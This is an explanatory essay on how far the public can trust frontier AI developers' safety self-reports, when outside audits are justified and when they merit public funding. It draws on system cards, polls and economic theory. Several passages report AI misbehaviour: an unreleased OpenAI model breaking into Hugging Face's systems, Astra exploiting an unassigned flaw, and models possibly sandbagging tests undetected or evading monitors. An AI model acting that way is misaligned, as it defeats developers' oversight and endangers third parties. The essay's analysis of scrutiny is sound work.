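# Public trust in large technology firms as AI developers: when independent scrutiny and public investment are justified

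## What AI companies report about their own safety, and who else can check it

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also run most of the safety tests on them and decide which results to publish. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceXAI (Grok). All five, along with the chip maker NVIDIA, signed a voluntary safety document that President Trump unveiled in September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the best.

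When AI companies release a major new model, they publish a system card, which describes their tests, the risks they found and their safeguards. They also publish safety frameworks, policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The law now requires some of this reporting, and OpenAI (2026) issued a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. System cards can be long. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's card for those models at more than 200 pages.

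A self-report is a safety claim or test result that a company publishes about its own models or conduct. Some self-reports are easy to test. If Anthropic writes that Claude refuses a certain kind of request, anyone with an account can check by making one. Most claims about serious risks are harder to test because the company holds the evidence. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves, and most frontier developers keep the weights of their best models secret. Outsiders can send such a model questions but cannot examine its internals. Developers also withhold their training data and most records of internal tests and incidents.

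Companies have decent reasons for much of this secrecy. Rivals could use their trade secrets, and a full account of how a safeguard works would help people who want to break it. Brundage and colleagues accept these reasons but point out that readers of public material can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, whether the result holds elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. They expect private information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where customers can't test them.

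One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Outsiders could not have discovered this gap by testing ChatGPT.

### From internal test to system card

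OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, has an unusually full public record. OpenAI claimed that Astra had reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability, but that the company's safeguards made the model fit for release.

The standard for both claims was OpenAI's own safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement). The company chose these three itself and moved persuasion out of the framework in the same revision. A model counts as Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

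OpenAI staff run the tests and report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, can ask for deeper testing, and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI uses outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. It may also redact or summarise the results it publishes.

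The public first heard about Astra's rating on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out the Critical level. It said it would have government agencies and AI safety organisations of its own choosing test the model. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its tightened security controls and let other Astra work continue. That may have been a sensible reading of the rule, but nobody outside the company could judge. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

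On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was Critical, and it judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. The Critical rating caused OpenAI some delay, which makes it somewhat more believable, though a reputation for powerful models can also help a company in the market. The judgement about safeguards, by contrast, allowed OpenAI to sell the model, and it is much harder to test because it concerns attacks that nobody has yet tried.

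The model came out two days later, together with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI chose the tests in the card and retired two older hacking tests because recent models had come too close to the maximum score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because some of those flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one it recalled.

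Stronger evidence came from a trial in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser without hints. Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI withheld the browser's name and the details of the attack, with good reason, since the flaws might still be unpatched. Without that information, no reader can repeat the most telling experiment in the card.

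OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the card in seven points for the general public. One of them is that people and software reading Astra's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would catch less than they had with its predecessor, which is a step backwards. The full card includes a blunter admission. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour when instructed to do badly on a test and hide the fact, and concluded that it would probably be unable to catch this reliably if the model tried it. Such admissions count in a self-report's favour, but they also show that a company can report its results honestly and still be wrong about its model.

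OpenAI kept changing the card after release. On 9 September it rewrote parts of the section on whether Astra behaves as intended, and on 22 September it replaced Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also needed corrections two days after publication, several of them trivial.

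### Who checks, and with what access

A developer's own safety staff have the best view of its models, but the developer can overrule, reassign or hurry them. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Outsiders may not even know a safety team's current status. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. A spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded it, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and readers had little information beyond the report and the denial.

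An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the company that tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards work. Developers engage evaluators by contract or invitation. For Astra, they included SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security firm. Evaluators are independent to varying degrees. The nonprofit METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but, as NPR noted, it also said in one of its reports that free use of their products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The public also often learns of evaluators' findings through the developer's own document. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites METR's testing to support one of its own assessments. In the same passage, it raises its rating of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's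 intentions, from "very low" to "low".

An audit is broader than an evaluation. It is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public. An evaluator might measure how well Astra writes attack code, while an auditor would ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework before releasing it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses something, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true, and they want audits to do both. They also grade audits by assurance level, which depends on how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own statements.

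Independent researchers, at universities or on their own, don't need an invitation from the company. They work mostly with released products and published documents, so a company has less influence over them, but they also have less access. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, employ technical staff and test some models before release by agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues credit these two institutes with finding problems that developers then fixed before launch, which is some evidence that outside testing finds problems the company doesn't already know about. Unlike all of these groups, regulators have legal powers, such as the power to demand information or impose fines.

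What any of these checkers can establish depends on what the company lets them see.

| Kind of access, shallowest first | What it allows | What still rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Giving the released model questions and tasks, with its safeguards on | Unreleased models, training and internal tests |
| Early model access | Testing before release, sometimes on a version that does not refuse dangerous requests | Whether the released version behaves the same, and what the company's own tests found |
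| Internal documents and model internals | Reading test records, incident reports and decisions; inspecting the weights and the model's internal activity | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff interviews | Asking those who ran the tests what went wrong and who overruled whom | Whatever staff do not know or will not tell |

How much access a checker needs depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. To verify that a company monitored all its training runs, a checker has to read the logs. The logs may not show whether managers pressured the safety staff, so a checker would have to ask people at the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release, and the public gets access only at external release.

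One limit of early access is time. SecureBio tested a version of Astra without the usual biological refusals, but had only four business days with it. OpenAI had agreed to five, and under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, NPR reported. The UK institute ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. To its credit, OpenAI included that caveat in the card, but a reader who skims the list of outside testers could still think they checked more than they did.

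Giving auditors deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other fields, such as letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has moved in this direction with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months.

### Trust and trustworthiness

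Public debate about AI companies often centers on whether people trust them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for more than twenty years that it is more useful to ask whether a person or institution is trustworthy, meaning that relying on them is warranted. Trust is an attitude that people feel or report to pollsters. "Trust is the response," she says in the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*. People often misjudge whether trust is warranted. O'Neill's 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gives the example of the financier Bernard Madoff, to whom supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions before his fraud came out. Her example of the opposite mistake is the parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and so exposed their children to a worse danger.

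She argues that polls cannot show who deserves trust, because people's attitudes may not match the evidence. Evidence about trustworthiness is much harder to get than evidence about attitudes, since untrustworthy people have to hide this to succeed. People usually need to judge a particular claim or promise rather than a whole profession or company, and for that they look for signs of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. For example, someone could think OpenAI's staff honest and able but still doubt the claim about Astra's safeguards because of what the company stood to gain from a release.

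People's behavior is not a reliable guide to their trust either. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, accepts that actions often reveal more than poll answers, since people who really mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. But she adds that behavior is poor evidence of trust or mistrust when people cannot opt out. People cannot opt out of much of the risk from frontier AI. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can avoid using it, but a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack had no say in the model's release.

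O'Neill argues that audits are worth having only if they show who is trustworthy and who is not, in a form that the people relying on them can use. She observes that Britain spent decades building increasingly elaborate accountability systems while reported trust declined. Some of those systems distorted the work they were supposed to measure, and many produced paperwork that ordinary people could not judge. No system of checks can provide a guarantee, because someone has to trust the checkers too.

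If she is right, outside scrutiny of AI companies has to be justified separately for each claim, taking into account the expense, the delay, the exposure of secrets, and the chance that a weak check gives a company credit it has not earned. The practical questions are then when outsiders should check what a frontier developer says about its own safety, and when the public should pay for the checking.

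## What surveys show about public trust in AI companies and in government

Most Americans doubt that companies will handle AI responsibly, and slightly more doubt that the government can regulate it well. Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February. It asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". People could answer a great deal, quite a bit, some, not too much, none or not sure. Pew randomised the order of the two questions to keep either from consistently influencing answers to the other.

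Of those surveyed, 59% had little or no confidence in the companies and 67% had little or no confidence in the government. Only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in companies, and 5% in the government. When Pew asked the same questions in August 2024, the share with little or no confidence was also 59% for companies but 62% for the government. The five-point rise for the government is more than sampling error would easily explain, and all of it came from people with no confidence at all, whose share rose from 21% to 26%.

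The overall figure stayed at 59%, but the parties moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), distrust of companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Distrust of the government fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, who are now the more distrustful party. The White House changed hands between the two surveys, so the most likely explanation is that people trust AI regulation more when their own party would be doing it.

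*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's full report on the February survey, found that about half of US adults now use chatbots, even though 63% of the same sample thought AI was advancing too quickly.

### How the question changes the answer

Pew's question about US companies using AI applies to both OpenAI and a bank that uses a chatbot to answer customers. Other pollsters have asked about narrower or broader groups, and their results differ.

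The polling firm Gallup and Bentley University ask whether people trust "businesses" to use AI responsibly. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted them a lot or some, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Trust fell from 30% to 20% among adults under 30 and from 41% to 35% among Republicans. Pew's finding that Republicans had grown less distrustful isn't directly comparable, because Pew compared 2026 with 2024 while Gallup compared it with 2025, and Gallup's "businesses" include every shop and employer in the country. Trust in the technology itself was low and had barely changed in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a separate survey of 3,152 adults in June.

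In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the results as net trust, the share who say a group can be trusted minus the share who say it cannot. AI companies scored -14, large technology companies -18 and the federal government -28. Respondents gave themselves +16. Adults earning over $100,000 rated AI companies at +11, while those earning under $50,000 rated them at -22. The government scored below the companies, as it did in Pew's survey, but Morning Consult asked about the government as a user of AI. Someone who distrusts the government's own use of AI might still want a federal agency to inspect AI companies.

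Morning Consult also tracks individual brands, and those results are much more favorable. It asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing, and ten leading AI brands averaged a net score of +8.5 in April 2026. ChatGPT scored +18 in the US, while the answers about OpenAI itself work out to about +9. Some 44% of people had no opinion of OpenAI, and around three-quarters had none of Anthropic. So much of the distrust of "AI companies" comes from people with no opinion of particular frontier developers.

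Morning Consult asked respondents about a list of statements on AI companies, which was the closest it came to asking about self-reports. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products, and 33% agreed that they dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. But even the most popular positive statement got only 31%, so the 87% who didn't agree that the companies are upfront do not all think they are hiding something.

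Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about society or about the person answering. In an autumn 2026 poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

In many other countries people trust their governments more. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, while 32% did not. Trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, with Germany at 70%. In Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an average of 54% across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would keep their data safe.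 These questions, too, concern different tasks, but the results don't support the idea that people everywhere trust governments less than companies.

The American figure in Pew's international comparison was 44%, far higher than in Pew's domestic surveys before and afterwards. A poll of registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), produced a figure between 44% and those lower results.

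| Survey of Americans | What they were judging | At least some trust or confidence | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | "The U.S. government" as a regulator of AI | 29% | 62% |
| Poushter and colleagues, March 2025 | "The United States" as a regulator of AI | 44% | 47% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | The federal government as a regulator of AI | 36% | 63% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | "The U.S. government" as a regulator of AI | 25% | 67% |

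Wording probably explains most of that 44%, although Americans may also have felt briefly more hopeful in early 2025. Respondents may have taken "the United States" to mean the whole country rather than officials in Washington, and Pew asked about it alongside China and the European Union. Pew also asked about "trust" instead of "confidence". International rankings are just as sensitive to wording. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed, whereas five countries ranked below the US in Pew's comparison.

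Sponsors can also choose which trade-off a survey presents. Ipsos (2026) polled 21 countries for Google and asked whether people preferred to advance science through AI innovation or to protect affected industries through regulation. Innovation was preferred by 58% and regulation by 41%. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled Americans and found that nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Both results could be accurate, because safety was central to the institute's question and absent from Google's.

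### What people want done about it

Americans disagree about whom to trust, but large majorities want AI to be tested. For example, the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, polled 1,601 Californian adults in June and July 2025. It found that 77% (57% strongly and 20% somewhat) wanted the government to make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm.

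Answers to this question are weaker evidence of support for outside scrutiny than they appear, because the question combines two requirements and has the companies do the testing. A Californian could agree with it and still be content with OpenAI's system cards. In the same survey, 72% thought organisations that invest in AI should help to set the guidelines for its safe use.

Two other surveys covered outside oversight directly. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system. The answers for and against publishing test results add up to 100%, which suggests that Verasight didn't offer an "unsure" option. Leaving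 out that option tends to inflate support. About half of the sample strongly supported independent review, which may be a better measure of firm opinion.

Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, is more useful because it asked about different testers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. The shares total well over 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one. Many may want a company to test its own models and an outsider to check them too.

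It is easy to tell a pollster that safety tests are a good idea, so questions that mention a downside are more informative. Vigers and Lall found that 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% would cut the rules to speed it up. Majorities of both parties agreed, although Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind. In *AI Governance*, Fathom tested support for verification "even if it slows innovation", and the public also put trust and accountability first. However, slower innovation is a vague downside, and people might answer differently if asked about a tax or a higher subscription fee.

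### From opinion to policy

Pew's 59% figure does not by itself justify compulsory audits, because people can misplace both trust and distrust, as O'Neill warns. Even if every American had trusted OpenAI in the summer of 2026, the gap in its monitoring would still have existed, and there would still have been a case for having someone look for it.

Much of the distrust also concerns things that a safety audit would not cover. When Klaus and colleagues asked Californians which AI risks worried them most, 72% named privacy and 65% named spam or fraud. Only 38% named help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, one of the main dangers that frontier developers test for. In Gallup's survey with Bentley, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs. An auditor's report on Astra's safeguards will do little to reassure someone who distrusts OpenAI because it might put them out of work.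 Even when an audit would cover what people worry about, a poll cannot show whether the audit would find anything, or whether it would work better than making companies pay for the harm they cause.

Pew asked people to rate the government and AI companies on different jobs. The 67% is therefore weak evidence for the opposite argument, that the government should not check the companies because people trust it even less. Someone could think that officials mean well but are very slow, and that AI companies are highly capable but will cut corners for money. That person would rate both poorly and might still want officials to check the companies.

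People who have little confidence in the government often want it to do more. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) began a survey on the same day as Pew and found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. TechEquity (2025) polled Californians and found that 70% wanted the government to set safeguards against the most common harms, even though 64% did not trust the federal government to control AI, so at least 34% held both views. TechEquity also reports a worry that officials may respond only to industry. People with that worry have a reason to want a regulator that companies cannot influence, rather than relying on the companies' own assurances.

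National polls show the same mixture. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (May 2026) reported that two-thirds of respondents expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that people doubted AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own and wanted the companies and the government to share the work. More saw the government's role as restricting AI than as promoting it.

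The government could require outside tests and leave the testing to independent experts, whom the public prefers. It might still choose bad experts or write bad rules, but that risk has to be judged by how agencies have performed rather than by polls, since confidence in agencies can swing by 20 points among Democrats in a year and a half.

Opinion data bear on legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that an institution has the right to do its job. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) argues that people may resist even a technically sound system of oversight if they distrust whoever runs it. In its survey of 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at six or higher out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate monitoring systems, respondents chose "none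 of the above" more often than any other single answer. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

Some people who chose "none of the above" may have had no opinion, which is how Sargent and colleagues treat the answer, but others could have been rejecting every candidate on the list, since "no oversight necessary" was a separate option. The question was also about running advanced AI, a bigger job than inspecting it. Still, the result fits Gallup's finding that people prefer independent experts. A scheme run by a federal agency alone would start with less goodwill, and it might lose one party's confidence whenever the presidency changed hands.

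A government that required outside testing could fairly claim public support. In a poll before the November 2026 midterm elections, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same about promoting innovation (Boston 25 News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

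Support for spending public money looks weaker. Klaus and colleagues asked Californians whether the state should create a shared computing cluster for AI research, with the aim of making AI safe and fair. In response, 45% were in favour, compared with the 77% who wanted companies to be required to test their systems. Most Democrats supported the cluster, but more Republicans opposed it than supported it. Paying for computers is different from paying for evaluators, but politicians should not assume that voters who want AI tested are willing to fund the tests.

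## When theory says outside checks and public money are worth their cost

Large majorities of Americans want powerful AI systems to be tested, but a popular policy can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Economists have identified several reasons a company might make safe products, and be open about them, without a government forcing it to. If those reasons apply to frontier AI developers, compulsory checks would mostly add expense and delay.

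The simplest reason to trust a company is that it has a reputation to protect. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the classic version of this argument. As Rasmusen summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers who expect future prices to exceed their costs will keep quality high to protect those profits. A company such as OpenAI, which hopes to earn a great deal from later models, has a lot to lose. The argument works well for faults that customers notice. If a new Claude model writes bad code, programmers will find out within days and can switch to a competitor. But it works badly for rare disasters, because a company that skimps on safety tests can, with luck, have the same record as a careful one for years.

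Liability also gives companies a motive to prevent harm, because they must pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, knowledge of the risk favours liability, since developers know their models better than officials do. Running costs probably favour it too, because courts act only after harm, while inspectors have to check everyone. The other two favour rules. A catastrophe could cost more than a company owns, and the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

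In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers discount harm they might never have to pay for. He concluded that using both is generally better than relying on one.

### Silence as bad news

A more surprising argument is that companies will voluntarily publish even their bad results. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and cannot lie about it, but can stay silent. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. By the same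 logic, a seller who promises at least six must have exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's statement, so the seller does best by stating the exact number.

The argument holds even for a monopolist selling a new product to customers who have never dealt with it before, which makes it relevant to AI. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misstate them. When there are several sellers, economists call the process unravelling. The best seller discloses to stand out, then the second best has the same motive, and so on until only the worst stays silent. If Anthropic published the results of a test of whether its model helps people make biological weapons and a rival did not, customers would assume that the rival had done badly. The rival would then publish too, unless its results were the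 worst possible. Grossman concluded that governments have no reason to require disclosure where it costs nothing, although they still need a law against lying.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research that followed, lists eight assumptions behind this result. Three matter most for AI: outsiders can verify a company's claims, disclosure costs little, and buyers understand both what the company publishes and what it means when the company withholds information.

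Grossman contrasts claims that anyone can check, such as a count of apples, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot check. A model's score on a public test is fairly close to the first kind of claim, while OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards made Astra fit for release is closer to the second. Milgrom adds a harder requirement, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders cannot verify that for a system card, because they do not know how many tests the company ran.

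The argument is also weaker because the company may not know the answer itself. As *Certification Design with Common Values* explains, Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that if some sellers do not know their own quality, sellers with bad news can hide among them. AI developers can plausibly claim not to know. OpenAI has admitted that it would probably fail to catch a model that deliberately did badly on a test, so a developer that reports no finding on this point might be hiding something or might not know.

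Disclosure also carries risks. Besides giving away trade secrets and helping attackers, published details could help a misaligned model get round its safeguards, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also cited the fear of lawsuits, and suggested legal protection for companies that report risks early. They favoured sharing general findings widely but keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Given these risks, a company may stay silent because its results are bad or because it reasonably wants secrecy, so customers can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst results.

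Developers may also share a motive for silence. Dranove and Jin note that all cigarette manufacturers, even those with less harmful cigarettes, were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking because the news would have put people off cigarettes in general. Similarly, a developer with a slightly safer AI model does not necessarily gain by explaining how dangerous such models are. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish alarming things about their own models.

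Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people treat silence as bad news, as the theory assumes. In their laboratory game, receivers had to guess information that only senders held. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Buyers of AI get such feedback about everyday quality but almost none about catastrophes. In a variation of Milgrom's model, buyers can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Buyers who understand this assume that the missing facts are no better than the worst one they heard. They are not fooled, but they still learn less than they would from hearing all the facts. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes AI suppliers as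 well placed to do the same, by highlighting flattering benchmarks and saying less about limitations and safety risks.

The theory therefore supports leaving companies alone on matters such as speed, price and coding ability, where customers can test the product and complain, but gives much less support for doing so on catastrophic risk. Even there, forcing companies to publish more can backfire. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that firms gather more information about risks when they are free to withhold bad news. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that cuts back its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. Grossman worries instead that if buyers can sue over any fact a seller left out, sellers will protect themselves by disclosing so much that nobody can find the important parts.

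These objections apply to publication more than to outside testing. A company cannot avoid bad news by choosing not to test its systems if someone else tests them, and an auditor can read secret material and publish only a conclusion.

### When other people bear the harm

Unravelling also depends on buyers paying less for a worse product. If the people at risk are not buyers, a company could disclose everything and still sell to customers who don't mind that others are harmed. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and it is the strongest theoretical reason for compulsory checks.

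In a hypothetical case, a company is deciding whether to run one more safety test before releasing a model. The delay would cost it $50 million. The test has a 1% chance of preventing $20 billion of harm, of which the company would bear 10% through lawsuits and lost business.

Society's expected gain from the test is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. The company's share is $20 million, less than the $50 million it would lose by testing, so even careful, honest managers would skip the test.

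Suppose the delay also costs users $300 million because they have to wait for a model that would have helped them treat patients or fix software. The total cost rises to $350 million, and the test is no longer worth running.

| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Company | Society, ignoring users' loss | Society, including users' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | 20 | 200 | 200 |
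| Cost of the delay | 50 | 50 | 350 |
| Net result | -30 | +150 | -150 |

In the last column the company is right to skip the test, but only by luck, since it ignored the users' loss and most of the harm. The answer also depends heavily on numbers that nobody could measure well. If the chance of preventing the harm were 2% instead of 1%, the expected gain would be $400 million and the test would be worthwhile. The break-even chance is 1.75%.

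The cost of delay is just as uncertain. Users lose less than $300 million if they can keep working with an older model or a rival's. If customers move to a rival, part of the company's $50 million loss is the rival's gain and should not count as a loss to society. Evaluators can also shorten the delay by testing the model while the company does other work on it. If that halved both losses without causing the evaluators to miss anything, the total would be $175 million and the check would pass the cost-benefit test by $25 million.

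Liability could in principle lead a company to test its model without an inspector. In the example, the company would choose to test if it had to bear more than 25% of the harm. But a court cannot make a company pay more than it has, and may be unable to connect the harm to the model. Grossman suggests a private version of liability, the warranty, in which a seller who cannot prove that a product is good can promise to pay if it breaks. That helps customers, but a warranty on Astra would do little for a hospital that never bought anything from OpenAI. Grossman was surprised that even sellers of ordinary products do not offer warranties more often.

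### How much a clean report should change anyone's mind

A check is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does, and that depends heavily on the checker. In a second invented example, a company's safety claim is 90% likely to be true before anyone checks it. The checker catches 60% of false claims and never rejects a true one.

Out of 1,000 such claims, 900 would be true and 100 false. The checker would catch 60 of the false ones and pass the other 40 along with the 900 true ones. A clean report would therefore be right 900 times out of 940, or about 96% of the time. A checker who catches only 10% would pass 90 false claims, and its clean reports would be right 900 times out of 990, or about 91%. In general, if *p* is the probability that the claim is true beforehand and *d* is the share of false claims that the checker catches,

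probability that the claim is true after a clean report = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

A clean report from the better checker cuts the remaining doubt from 10% to about 4%, while one from the weaker checker cuts it only to about 9%. If a hospital wanted 95% confidence before it used a model, only the better checker's report would be enough. The weaker checker's report could do harm if the hospital thought it was just as good, because the hospital would then be taking about twice the risk it expected. Nobody can tell *d* from a clean report alone. It depends on the checker's skill and access, and on whether the checker can risk annoying the company, which is a particular worry when the company pays the fee.

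Real checkers raise false alarms. If the better one also rejected 5% of true claims, a clean report would still be right about 96% of the time, so readers would hardly notice a difference. Companies would notice, because the checker would reject 105 claims out of 1,000, and 45 of those would be true. Where each rejection delays a release, false alarms could easily become the scheme's biggest drawback.

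### Methods that everyone can use

Nobody knows how to do some of the most valuable checks yet. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two most demanding of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible, and they want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund the missing research. Several of the authors work for organisations that might benefit, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, but a standard economic argument supports their proposal.

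A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. A published method for catching models that deliberately fail tests would be close to one. Suppose it would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $3 million to each of ten companies and evaluators. Together they would gain $30 million, but none would pay $10 million to get $3 million, and each would prefer to wait for another to develop it. Much of the benefit would also go to members of the public who have no way to pay for their share. Dranove and Jin make a similar point about information on product quality, which is most worth producing when its total value to consumers is large compared with the cost of collecting it.

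Markets sometimes solve this problem without taxes. Dranove and Jin recount that American fire insurers set up a bureau in 1894 to test electrical devices for a fee, which became Underwriters Laboratories. John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909, and *Consumer Reports* has tested household goods since 1936. The fire insurers had a reason to set up testing because they paid when buildings burned down. Insurers who covered large AI losses would have a similar reason, and AI companies could also pool money for better tests, since all of them would gain.

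Some evaluation is not a public good, either. A confidential test of one company's model mostly serves that company and the people its model might hurt, so it is reasonable for the company to pay, as long as it cannot choose a lenient checker. Some tests lose their value when everyone has them, because the answers can end up in a model's training data, as may have happened with Astra and ExploitBench. The theoretical case for public money is therefore strongest for basic methods and shared tools, and much weaker for routine checks on a profitable company.

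### What governments get wrong

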